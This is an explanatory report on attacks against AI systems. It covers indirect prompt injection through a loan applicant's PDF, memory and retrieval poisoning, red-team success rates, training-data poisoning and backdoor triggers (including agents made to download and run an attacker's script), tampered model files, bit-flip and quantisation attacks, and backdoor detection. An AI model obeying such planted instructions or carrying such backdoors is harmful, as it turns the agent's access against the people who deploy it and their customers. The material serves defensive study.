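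4. The model outputs a request to mark the income as verified. The software checks that the request has the right format and that the assistant has permission to use the tool. It does, so the software changes the record.
5. The software appends a message confirming the change. The model continues from a text in which the income is verified, and writes a favourable recommendation. The officer sees an ordinary summary.

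The software correctly established that the request came from the assistant, but it could not detect that the applicant was behind it. Security specialists call a program like the assistant a confused deputy, because an outsider can get it to use privileges that the outsider lacks. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) recommends thinking of prompt injection as a confused deputy problem. Developers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable".

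### How access increases the harm

An injected instruction can only use the access that the system gives the model. David C advises developers to assume the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to the model's tools. The same PDF could therefore do very different amounts of damage at different banks:

| What the assistant can do | What the hidden text could cause |
|---|---|
| Read one application and write a recommendation | A bad recommendation, which the officer may notice |
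| Also read other customers' files | Another customer's details in a summary that only the officer sees |
| Also send email | Those details in the applicant's inbox |
| Also change records or make payments | A false record or a fraudulent payment |

An attacker can steal data this way only if the agent has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can send information out. Email is the obvious channel, but an agent that can only open web pages may also leak data, because the attacker can tell it to include the data in the address it requests. Sabotage requires less, since an agent with no access to private data can still delete files or approve a loan if it reads untrusted content and has a suitable tool.

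The risk also depends on how many agents read the text. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 gives the example of one malicious email sent to a thousand inboxes. If each user's agent independently had a 0.1% chance of following the instruction, the chance that at least one would follow it would be about 63%. In practice the agents wouldn't be fully independent, since many would run the same model, and a message that worked on one would probably work on others.

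### Web pages, images, memory and retrieval

Anyone can publish a web page and hide text in it from human visitors by making the text tiny or matching its color to the background. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents* reports that security researchers have already found such pages in use.

Text can also reach a model inside an image. An agent that operates a graphical interface receives screenshots, so words in an advert or a profile picture may become part of its input. A filter that checks only the text of a page would miss them. An attacker who knows the model's parameters could in principle use the gradient methods developed to attack image classifiers to make an innocent-looking picture act like an instruction.

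Some assistants save notes, such as a user's preferences, and the software adds them to the input in later conversations. If the bank's assistant did this, the applicant's PDF could include an instruction to save a note that applicants from a certain employer need no income check. The note would affect later applications even after the bank deleted the PDF. It would also look more trustworthy than an instruction in a stranger's document, because it would be among the assistant's own notes.

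In retrieval poisoning, the attacker plants a passage in the collection that a system searches before answering. Many search components turn each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and return the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. The attack therefore has to succeed twice:

P(attack succeeds) = P(passage retrieved) × P(model follows it, given retrieval)

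If the search returns the passage for half of the relevant questions and the model follows it one time in ten, the attack works for 5% of those questions. An attacker can make retrieval more likely by writing the passage to resemble the question they expect. The security company HiddenLayer demonstrated such attacks on Google's Gemini for Workspace in 2024, using documents shared through Google Drive.

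A poisoned passage doesn't have to contain an instruction. If someone adds a false lending rule to the bank's policy documents, the assistant may apply it while doing exactly what the bank asked, and software that looks for injected commands would find none. Unlike poisoned training data, a false document or planted note leaves the model's parameters unchanged, so the bank can undo the attack by finding and deleting the text, then correcting any decisions based on it.

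### The comparison with SQL injection

Vassilev and colleagues compare prompt injection to SQL injection, which has a similar cause. Suppose a website looks up customers by name, and a carelessly written program pastes whatever a visitor types into a database command. A visitor can type punctuation that ends the name early, followed by a new command, and the database will run it. As with the PDF, the program has mixed an outsider's data with its own instructions.

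Programmers can prevent this with a parameterised query. The program sends the database a command with a gap where the name should go, and the database works out the structure of the command before it receives the name. It then treats whatever fills the gap as a name, even if the visitor wrote it as a command.

This works because a database handles commands and data differently. According to David C, a language model makes no such distinction and only predicts the next token, so it's quite possible that nobody will ever find an equally complete fix for prompt injection. The comparison is dangerous because developers who know about SQL injection may expect such a fix and build products that depend on it.

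The two positions are compatible, since NIST's comparison concerns the cause and the NCSC's objection concerns the remedy. The objection matters more to someone designing a system. The bank can decide some things before the assistant reads a document, such as which customer's record the assistant may open. But it can't decide the recommendation then, because that depends on the document. Even a future model with a separate channel for instructions would have to interpret what it reads, so a false claim that the underwriters had approved the loan might still mislead it.

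David C also sees a warning in the history of SQL injection. Researchers described the attack in the 1990s, but it peaked around 2010, when many websites relied on databases and few had protected them. Better defaults came only after a decade of breaches. Developers are now adding language models to most kinds of software, and David C expects a similar wave of breaches may follow if they don't design for prompt injection.

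### How often injections succeed

Most success rates come from red teaming, in which people or programs attack a system with permission to find its weaknesses. The rates depend heavily on the number of attempts. In a test by the security company Gray Swan, reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a single strong attack got past Opus 4.5's safeguards 4.7% of the time. The rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with 100. If the attempts had been independent, the rates would have been about 38% and 99%. The rate at 100 attempts was probably lower because some scenarios were much harder to attack than others.

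*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a public competition in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models and got more than 62,000 policy violations, a success rate of about 3.4%. The paper's average success rates for each type of attack are higher, presumably because it calculates them on a different basis. Indirect injections succeeded 27.1% of the time and direct ones 5.7%. For prohibited actions, the rates were 36.8% and 4.2%. When the organisers replayed a selection of the attacks, most models failed in nearly every scenario within ten queries. These attacks also worked on two models that hadn't been in the competition.

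Dziemian and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report on a later competition devoted to indirect injection. Its 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, and 8,648 succeeded, or about 3.2%. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates aren't directly comparable with the 27.1% from 2025, partly because this competition had a second objective, which was to hijack an agent without the user noticing (Dziemian, *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, 2026).

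Participants in both competitions could learn from their failures, but Gray Swan's benchmark is a fixed set of about 1,800 attacks from the competitions, chosen largely because they worked on several models. It measures the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds in a given scenario. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports 8.5% for that model with safeguards on. Anthropic reports 1.0% for Fable 5.1, with its general safeguards on but those specific to prompt injection off.

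iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports figures that Gray Swan published in December 2026. Attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and its Gemini 4 Carbon 2.5% within 15 attacks, the lowest rates in the tracker. The article doesn't specify which safeguards were on, so ranking these models against the September results for Fable 5.1 and Astra would be unwise.

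Anthropic warns that fixed sets of known attacks can give a false sense of security, and its other tests of Fable 5.1 support this. Most of those tests used Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that improves by trial and error. The safeguards against injection were mainly probes, which check tool results for planted instructions before the model acts on them. The browser test also had a classifier that could block dangerous actions.

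| Test of Fable 5.1 | Attempts per scenario | Success rate, injection safeguards off | Success rate, injection safeguards on | Scenarios with a success, off / on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, earlier Shade attacker | 200 | 9.26% | 2.05% | 31 / 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger Shade attacker | 200 | 56.87% | 12.80% | 38 / 36 of 40 |
| Graphical interface, Shade attacker | 200 | 0.07% | 0.07% | 2 / 2 of 14 |
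| Browser, fixed attacks | 10 | 2.64% | 0% | 10 / 0 of 110 |

On the coding part of the fixed benchmark, the attack success rate within 15 attempts was 0.3%. The stronger Shade attacker succeeded in 38 of 40 coding scenarios, and in 36 with the probes on.

The Shade attackers had an unusual advantage because Gray Swan trained them on the same scenarios it used for the test. Real attackers usually don't know exactly what task an agent will be doing, and 200 attempts might well get them noticed. However, anyone can subscribe to a popular coding agent and practise on it before attacking someone else's. The 56.87% is still probably too high as a forecast for ordinary users, but it shows that the low score on the fixed benchmark depended on which attacks the benchmark contained.

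A safeguard against misuse led to most of the successful attacks in the coding tests. When Fable 5.1's classifier detects a possible cybersecurity request, the system can pass the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the test with the stronger attacker, about 64% of requests went to Opus 4.8, and all the successful attacks came from its responses. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. This doesn't prove that Fable 5.1 would have resisted the rest, since the classifier may have diverted the most dangerous ones. But it shows why testing has to cover the whole system, including the fallback model.

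### Whether more capable models resist better

Newer models have generally done better on the same benchmark. The attack success rate over 15 attempts fell from 27.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra, and from 6.5% for Anthropic's Fable 5 to 1.0% for Fable 5.1. Results for agents that operate a graphical interface have also improved. VentureBeat reported that in February 2026, attackers with 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time against Claude Opus 4.6 without safeguards and 57.1% of the time with them. Seven months later, Fable 5.1 failed in two of 14 scenarios, or 14%, although the attacker may have changed.

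But developers have also trained newer models more heavily against injection, so these comparisons can't show that general capability is the cause. A more capable model may be better at recognising a suspicious instruction but also at carrying one out.

Results for models from the same generation are mixed. Claude Sonnet 5 is smaller and less capable than Opus 5, but the stronger coding attacker succeeded on 19.47% of attempts against Sonnet 5 and 90.93% against Opus 5. Both models used extended thinking, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Sonnet 5 also did better in the browser test, at 0.28% against 2.09%. Opus 5 did better with a graphical interface, at 0.18% against 2.25%. The fallback to Opus 4.8 may explain part of the coding gap, since Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 never used it in the earlier coding test. It can't explain the whole gap, because the stronger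 attacker also succeeded against Opus 5 itself.

OpenAI says Astra resists injections because of adversarial training, in which the model practises on injections generated by an automated attacker called GPT-Red. In OpenAI's own tests, which also use GPT-Red, Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect injections, up from 96.23% for its predecessor, and 99.99% of direct ones. A model should do well against the kind of attacker it trained with, so outside tests are more informative. If Astra failed independently on 0.21% of attempts, at least one of 15 attempts would succeed about 3% of the time, but Gray Swan measured 8.5%.

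Resistance also varies widely between developers. In the December tracker that iAfrica describes, Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL failed 94.3% of the time within 15 attacks, while Anthropic's models came close behind Google's. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's chief scientist, warned that attackers are becoming more sophisticated and now use long passages resembling computer code that models mistake for genuine instructions.

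## Corrupted training data

Poisoning means corrupting training data, or the training process, to change what a model learns. A web page with hidden instructions can mislead an assistant that reads it, and it can also change a future model if a developer collects it as training data.

Some attackers poison training data to make a model useless. The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues describes an early attack on spam filters in which the attacker sent spam full of words common in legitimate mail. A filter that gives "meeting" a weight of −2 and "agenda" −3 would raise both weights after training on such messages. It would then start blocking real invitations, and its users might switch it off.

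Other attackers poison the training data so that the model still works but gives a wrong answer on a few chosen inputs, such as one person's loan application. A backdoor is more flexible because it changes the model's answer on any input that contains a trigger the attacker chose.

Let *w′* be the parameters after training on the poisoned data. General degradation means making the average risk *R*(*w′*) large. A targeted attack keeps *R*(*w′*) low but gets the attacker's answer *y*\* on a chosen input *x*\*. A backdoor also keeps *R*(*w′*) low, while making

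E[*L*(*T*(*x*), *y*\*, *w′*)]

small, where *T*(*x*) is the input *x* with the trigger added.

### How a trigger takes hold

Suppose a spammer wants a backdoor in a toy filter that gives "prize" a weight of +3 and "free" +1. The spammer picks a word that hardly anyone uses in email, such as "quoll", and gets messages containing "free", "prize" and "quoll" into the training data with the label "legitimate". Training then goes as follows:

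1. "Quoll" starts with a weight of zero, so a poisoned message totals 4 and the filter gives it a 98% chance of being spam. The label disagrees, so the loss is high.
2. Gradient descent lowers the weight of every word in the message. With cross-entropy loss and a step size of 0.1, each weight falls by 0.1 × 0.98, or about 0.1.
3. Real spam pushes the weights of "free" and "prize" back up. No other message contains "quoll", so nothing pushes its weight back.
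4. If the other weights stay roughly where they were, "quoll" reaches −4 after about 50 poisoned messages and −6 after about 130. The poisoned message now totals −2, and the filter gives it a 12% chance of being spam.

An ordinary accuracy test will miss this. A word that doesn't appear in a message adds nothing to that message's total, so if no test message contains "quoll", the filter scores about as well as before. To detect the attack, the tester would have to guess the trigger. General degradation is much easier to notice because it lowers accuracy.

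Training can similarly teach a neural network to associate a trigger with an answer, even though the network has no separate weight for each word. NIST credits the first such backdoor attack to researchers who, in 2017, added a small patch to some training images and changed the labels on those images. The resulting classifier gave the attacker's label to any image with the patch.

### Poison with correct labels

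Checking the labels would expose the "quoll" messages, which are obviously spam, but not clean-label poisoning, in which every example has the right label. Attackers often have to use clean-label poisoning because they don't control the labels. Anyone can submit a file to a service that collects malware, for instance, but antivirus software assigns the label.

One method, feature collision, makes an example look like one thing to people and another to the network. Suppose the attacker wants a model to classify a particular photograph *t* of a cat as a dog. Let *φ*(*x*) be the list of numbers that represents an image *x* inside the network just before it chooses an answer. The attacker starts with a photograph *b* of a dog and searches for the image *x* that minimises

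‖*φ*(*x*) − *φ*(*t*)‖² + *β*‖*x* − *b*‖²

The first term makes the network represent *x* like the cat, the second keeps *x* looking like the dog, and *β* sets the balance between them. An annotator correctly labels *x* "dog". Training on this example then teaches the model to classify anything with that representation as "dog", including the photograph of the cat.

Clean-label backdoors usually need more poisoned examples than backdoors with false labels. Attackers don't face this trade-off when they poison a language model's pretraining data, because pretraining uses no labels and treats the next word in the text as correct, even if an attacker wrote it.

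### Poisoning from outside

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed how an outsider can get material into a dataset for very little money. NIST says that poisoning is difficult in the real world because it requires control over the training process. This common view is reasonable for a hospital that trains a model only on its own records, but misleading for models trained on the public web.

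Some large image datasets, such as LAION-400M, are only lists of web addresses with captions. Each developer downloads the pictures separately, sometimes when the list is years old. By then some of the domain names have expired, and whoever buys one can put any picture at its listed addresses. Carlini and colleagues estimated that $60 would buy control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 pictures. They bought some expired domains themselves, served only error messages from them, and counted more than 800 downloads of various datasets that they could have poisoned.

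"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" tested this kind of attack by replacing 1,000 pictures in a copy of LAION-400M, a dataset of captioned pictures from the web, and training a model on the result. The replaced pictures made up 0.00025% of the dataset. An attacker who buys a web domain can change the pictures it hosts but not the captions stored in the dataset, so the test replaced pictures whose captions already named the object the model was meant to see. The attack changed the model's answer on a chosen picture 60% of the time. Buying the domains that hosted the replaced pictures would have cost at most $1,000.

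Attackers can also exploit Wikipedia's official snapshots, which developers use as training data. The snapshots copy articles in a predictable order on known dates, so an attacker can edit an article just before it is copied, and the snapshot will keep the edit even if a volunteer soon reverts it. Carlini and colleagues estimated from past edits that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English articles this way, although bans and limits on editing would probably reduce the figure. They also searched two image datasets for signs that anyone had already exploited expired domains, and found none.

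### The 250-document study

Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control some percentage of the training data. In October 2025, a team from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). They trained language models of four sizes from scratch on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. For each combination of model size and data amount, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data. They trained three models with each number of poisoned documents, for a total of 72 models.

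The trigger was the word "SUDO" in angle brackets, which was meant to make the model produce gibberish. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of a real document, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 random tokens.

To measure the attack's success, the researchers had the models continue 300 ordinary excerpts, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the outputs. Perplexity is *e* raised to the average loss per token, so it is low for fluent text and high for gibberish. A rise of more than 50 meant that the text had clearly broken down. With 250 poisoned documents, models of every size easily exceeded that threshold. The last column below gives approximate values from Anthropic's published charts.

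| Parameters | Training tokens | Poisoned share of tokens | Rise in perplexity by the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 240 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 410–520 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 400–500 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 400–500 |

The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, yet 250 poisoned documents were enough for the attack to succeed on both. With 100, the attack failed at every model size.

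Whether an attack needs a fixed share or a fixed number of documents matters more as datasets grow. In a dataset of ten million documents, 250 poisoned documents make up 0.0025%. If the attack needed that share, an attacker would have to plant 5,000 documents in a dataset of 200 million. If it needs a fixed number, 250 are still enough. In that case, collecting more data doesn't protect the developer, and may increase the risk if the data comes from more places that an attacker can reach.

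The toy spam filter suggests why the number of poisoned messages might matter. A clean message without "quoll" doesn't change that word's weight, so even if a million of them are added, an attacker still needs about 130 poisoned messages. The comparison with a language model is rough, because a language model uses the same parameters for the trigger and ordinary text, so further clean training can weaken a backdoor. Souly and colleagues found that it did in a separate experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German.

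Souly and colleagues didn't test models above 13 billion parameters or check whether the gibberish backdoor would survive the later training that turns a language model into a chatbot. Gibberish is also easy to teach and fairly harmless. Anthropic notes that earlier research found it harder to plant backdoors that write vulnerable code or bypass safety training. Souly and colleagues also put the poisoned documents directly into the training data, whereas a real attacker would have to get them past the developer's crawler and filters.

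Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how many comments on public web pages would get that far. They simulated the process on real crawled pages without posting anything:

P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(text extraction keeps the comment) × P(page passes the filters)

The three factors were 3.4%, 71.9% and 5.5%, which multiply to about 0.13%. Getting 250 poisoned pages into the data would therefore take attempts on roughly 190,000 pages. Only about 6,500 of those would have comments, so an attacker with automated posting software could probably manage it. But the comments averaged 37.5 words, far shorter than the documents in the 250-document study, so 250 of them might not be enough.

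### Backdoors that make an agent act

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to plant a more dangerous behaviour. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that types commands into a computer terminal. When the trigger appeared, the agent was supposed to download a script from the attacker's website and run it. The attacker could rewrite the script at any time.

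The most effective poison consisted of ordinary-looking technical documents that mentioned, as a fact, that the trigger calls for the command, without any examples of an agent issuing it. The largest agent issued the command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of prompts when the trigger was a file path containing a certain company's name, compared with 10.5% when it was a string of rare characters planted in the agent's input. With poison written as sample conversations, the rates were 3.2% for the file path and 0% for the rare characters.

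The file path is also the more worrying trigger because the victim's request can contain it. Ordinary tests did not reveal the poisoning. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for an unpoisoned model, and no poisoned agent issued the command on a standard set of terminal tasks.

However, 0.1% of the training data was about 500,000 documents. When Hu and colleagues used 2,500, the largest agent issued the command on only 1.4% of prompts within 32 tries. That result comes from a single training run with the rare-character trigger, and they didn't test the file path with so few documents. They also trained every model on the same amount of text, so they couldn't tell whether this behaviour depends on the number of poisoned documents or their share of the data. For now, the 250-document figure applies to making a model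 produce gibberish, and there is little reason to think that many would be enough to hijack an agent.

### Fine-tuning and human feedback

Developers often get fine-tuning data from contractors or other third parties, and one of them could be an attacker. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Again, the number of poisoned examples largely determined the attack's success, and raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference.

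Human feedback offers another way in, through the reward model that predicts which responses people prefer. For a prompt *x*, a preferred response *y*⁺ and a rejected one *y*⁻, the usual loss is

−ln *σ*(*r*(*x*, *y*⁺) − *r*(*x*, *y*⁻))

where *r* is the reward model's score and *σ* the logistic function. A dishonest annotator can swap the two responses whenever the prompt contains a trigger, so that the reward model learns to score harmful answers highly in those cases. Reinforcement learning then passes the preference on to the language model.

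Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested poisoning at two stages of training in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*. They first poisoned 90 of the 4,500 examples (2%) that taught a model to refuse. The trigger then produced harmful answers more than 90% of the time, but later training on clean human preference data brought this close to zero. Poisoning 5% of the preference data alone also failed. The backdoor worked when they poisoned both datasets with the same trigger. The clean training had apparently suppressed the backdoor without removing it, so a developer who tested the two attacks separately would have underestimated the danger.

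Results are mixed on whether larger models keep more of a backdoor through clean training. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, they did. Graf and colleagues found the opposite with poison that made models favour one company over another. At the highest dose of poison, fine-tuning left a shift of 7.4 percentage points in their smallest model and 2.6 in their largest. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025), clean training almost erased an ordinary backdoor from a 1.5-billion-parameter model but barely affected another designed to persist. Developers therefore can't rely on later training to remove the effects of poisoned data.

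### Protecting the data

Provenance records show where each piece of data came from and who changed it. *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency wrote with other agencies in the US, UK, Australia and New Zealand, recommends keeping these records in a signed log that allows additions but no edits. After an attack, such a log can help a developer find the source of the poisoned data and remove everything else that came from it. But the log doesn't show whether data is harmful, and a poisoned comment may appear on a reputable site.

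Cryptographic hashes can stop the expired-domain attack. A hash is a short value computed from a file, and nobody can feasibly find a different file with the same value. If whoever compiles an image list publishes a hash for each picture, developers can discard any picture that no longer matches its hash.

Hash checks also reject harmless changes, such as when honest website owners resize or re-encode their pictures. Carlini and colleagues checked a dataset of 3.3 million images from 2018 and found 2.9 million still online, of which only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. More tolerant hashes would accept the harmless changes, but an attacker can fool them. Hashes also can't help if the data was already poisoned when someone computed them, or if a developer crawls the open web and has no trusted earlier copy. The NSA advises organisations not to use web-crawled data they can't check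 properly.

The simplest remedy for Wikipedia is to delay each snapshot so that volunteers have time to revert bad edits. Carlini and colleagues estimate that waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of vandalism caught from 50% to 90%.

Developers can try to filter the poison out of the training data. One early method drops any example that lowers the model's accuracy, which works against poison meant to make the model worse overall but not against a backdoor that leaves accuracy unchanged. Other methods look for examples that differ from the rest. According to NIST, these work better when the poison is a fairly large share of the data, so a few hundred poisoned documents among millions are hard to catch. If an attack needs 250 documents to get through and a filter catches 99% of them, the attacker must plant 25,000. This makes the attack much harder, but attackers can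 test their documents against filters that developers have made public.

Rewriting the training text with another model can also help. Graf and colleagues found that this removed gibberish poison but kept about two-thirds of false claims. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) built a poison that survived 11 defences applied to the data, including paraphrasing every example. They say a defender couldn't filter it out even knowing exactly how they had inserted it, and they recommend examining the trained model as well.

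The NSA also suggests adding clean examples to outnumber the poisoned ones. Results that Souly and colleagues published five months later make this look unreliable, at least when the developer mixes the two.

Robust training limits the effect of poisoned examples that get into the training data. A developer can split the data into 100 separate parts, train a model on each and use the majority vote. If 70 models vote to reject a loan and 30 vote to approve it, an attacker would need at least 20 poisoned examples to produce a tie, because each example is in only one part and can change at most one vote. This minimum is mathematically proven, but it offers little protection against someone who can plant 250 examples and reach every part. Each model is also trained on only a hundredth of the data, which would be a serious drawback for a large language model.

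NIST notes that most defences against backdoors were designed for image classifiers with fixed triggers. Since developers can't guarantee clean data, Hu and colleagues think it is more practical to check an agent's commands before they run. Their attack can't do any damage until the agent runs the malicious command, whatever the trigger.

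## Altered models, copied models and extracted data

An attacker who can change a finished model doesn't need to poison its training data. Many companies download models from public sites, adapt them and run them on rented computers, and outsiders may be able to interfere at each stage. Even an attacker who can't change a model may be able to copy it, or recover some of its training data, by sending it queries.

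### Malicious downloads

A downloaded model consists of parameters and the code that runs them, and an attacker can tamper with either. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends ordinary malware scanners as the first defence against tampered code. These scanners are little help against a backdoor in the parameters, which are numbers, not code.

HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a fake version of an OpenAI model. Its page was nearly identical to OpenAI's, except for instructions to run a script. The script downloaded malware that stole passwords and cryptocurrency wallets from Windows computers. The fake reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers these figures almost certainly inflated, since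 657 of the accounts that liked it had names that looked automatically generated.

Loading a model file can be enough to compromise a computer. Python's pickle format stores instructions for rebuilding an object, so opening a pickle file can run whatever commands its creator included. heise online's *Hugging Face: Malicious ML models uncovered on development platform* reports on model files that used this to give an attacker remote control of the victim's computer. These attacks targeted the computer and used the model mainly as bait.

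### Altered parameters

Anyone can fine-tune a published model and offer the result under a similar name. In a November report on Chinese models, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and another House committee warn that companies can adapt a model, rename it and build it into products without disclosing its origin. But a copy can behave worse than the original without having been attacked. *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (2026) cites evidence that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training even when the data is harmless.

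An attacker may also be able to change parameters while the model is running. Memory chips store each bit as a small electric charge. If a program accesses the same rows of a chip rapidly enough, charge can leak from neighbouring rows and flip bits there, an effect called Rowhammer. One flipped bit can change a parameter greatly. For example, many models store each parameter in 16 bits, five of which hold an exponent, and flipping the highest exponent bit turns 0.5 into 32,768.

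In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) flipped eight bits on an Nvidia A6000 graphics processor. A single flip could reduce the accuracy of five image classifiers by 56% to 80%. The researchers assumed that the attacker could run programs on the same processor as the victim, and that the processor's owner had turned error correction off. CyberInsider describes a later attack, GPUThor, that works with error correction on, although Nvidia says it caused no flips on some other types of memory.

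Most of these attacks make a model useless, which its owner will probably notice. But *BridgeHammer* (2026) describes earlier work in which one flipped bit installed a backdoor in some models. An attacker can also leave the parameters unchanged and alter the software that multiplies them, so checking the parameters wouldn't reveal the attack. Security Affairs' *GPUBreach exploit uses GPU memory bit-flips to achieve full system takeover* quotes researchers who reduced accuracy from 80% to 0% this way.

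### Models that turn harmful when compressed

Quantisation rounds a model's parameters so that they can be stored with fewer bits and the model can run on cheaper hardware. An attacker can exploit this rounding. Suppose the owner of the toy spam filter rounds every weight to the nearest whole number. A spam message contains ten words with a weight of +0.45 and two with a weight of −0.55, so the weights total 3.4 and the original filter gives the message a 97% chance of being spam. After rounding, the ten words weigh 0 and the two weigh −1, so the total is −2 and the chance falls to 12%.

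An attacker who knows how the owner will round the weights can choose such values in advance, and tests of the published filter won't reveal the problem. According to *Quantization as a Malicious Task* (2026), quantisation can set off harmful behaviour in a language model without any trigger in the input. In *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments*, the attacker publishes only an adapter, a small set of extra parameters that users add to a model they already trust. The attacker doesn't know which quantisation settings those users will choose.

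Compression can also hide an ordinary backdoor. *Quantization Blindspots* (2025) tested backdoor defences on models compressed to 8 bits. Every defence it tested failed, while the backdoors still worked more than 99% of the time. A company should therefore test the compressed version it plans to run.

### Backdoors that nobody can feasibly detect

Better tests may not be enough if the attacker trained the model. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that pays a dishonest company to train its loan classifier. The company then secretly charges applicants to tell them how to change the last digits of their requested amount so that the bank approves the loan.

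Let *h* be an honestly trained classifier that outputs +1 for approval and −1 for rejection, and *h̃* the company's version. The company also keeps a secret key. With the key, it can turn any application *x* into a very similar *x′* such that

*h̃*(*x′*) = −*h̃*(*x*)

The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm without the key can distinguish *h̃* from *h* noticeably better than guessing. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem.

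Goldwasser and colleagues prove this for two kinds of tester. The weaker tester can submit applications and see the answers but can't look inside the classifier. To deceive this tester, the company uses a digital signature, a value that only the holder of a secret key can compute but that anyone can check. The company adds a check to the classifier that reverses the answer if the last digits of the application contain a valid signature of the rest. To find even one application on which *h̃* and *h* disagree, the tester would have to forge a signature. This works for any model, as long as forging signatures is infeasible. However, someone who can read the parameters might notice the check.

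For the stronger tester, who has all the parameters and the training data, the proof covers only certain simple models, such as networks with a single hidden layer built from random features. The company runs the agreed training algorithm on the real data and tampers only with the algorithm's random numbers. Detecting the tampering would mean solving problems that cryptographers believe are hard, including some about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). Nobody has proved that these problems are hard, and the result doesn't show that anyone could hide a backdoor this well in a large language model.

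The bank could try to disable a backdoor without finding it, but Goldwasser and colleagues show that a little further training doesn't remove the signature version. Adding noise to each application, as in randomised smoothing, works only if the bank knows how large the changes to applications will be. The bank could also supply the random numbers itself and demand a proof that the company trained the model correctly. That would help if the bank only rented the company's computers, but not if it also relied on the company to decide how to train the model.

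An outsider who can only poison the training data has less power. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that an attacker can't achieve this kind of secrecy through the labels of poisoned examples alone. The attacker's model learns to recognise triggers from labelled examples, and a defender with as many examples can use the same training to learn what counts as a trigger. If the rule is too hard for the defender to learn, the attacker's model won't learn it either. But the proof assumes the defender has labelled examples of the trigger, which someone checking a newly downloaded model will seldom have.

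### What detectors find in practice

Researchers mostly test detectors on much cruder backdoors. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that relies on language models' tendency to memorise poisoned examples. The scanner gives the model only the markers that normally precede a user's message, has it generate text under 510 settings, and picks out strings that keep recurring. It then adds each string to ordinary prompts. A trigger tends to make the model pay little attention to the rest of the prompt and produce unusually predictable text, so the scanner ranks the strings by these two effects.

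The scanner doesn't need to find the exact trigger. In the smallest model that Bullwinkel and colleagues used to test partial triggers, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produce a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With only 13 clean models, however, a scanner that wrongly flags one in ten would still have about a 25% chance of raising no false alarms. The scanner reconstructed a working trigger for most but not all of the six models with backdoors that make them write insecure code.

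Other backdoors leak less into a model's output. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a backdoor that responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 texts generated without a prompt was related to the backdoor.

For *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models with up to 70 billion parameters. They assumed that the defender has the parameters and knows what harmful behaviour to look for. Three methods that use gradients to search for a trigger never found the right one and produced general-purpose jailbreaks instead. Testing about 24,000 candidate strings found the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well, but Hughes and colleagues had included the trigger among the candidates. A real defender could try every one-token trigger, but not every five-token trigger, because a vocabulary of 32,000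 tokens allows more than 10²² of them.

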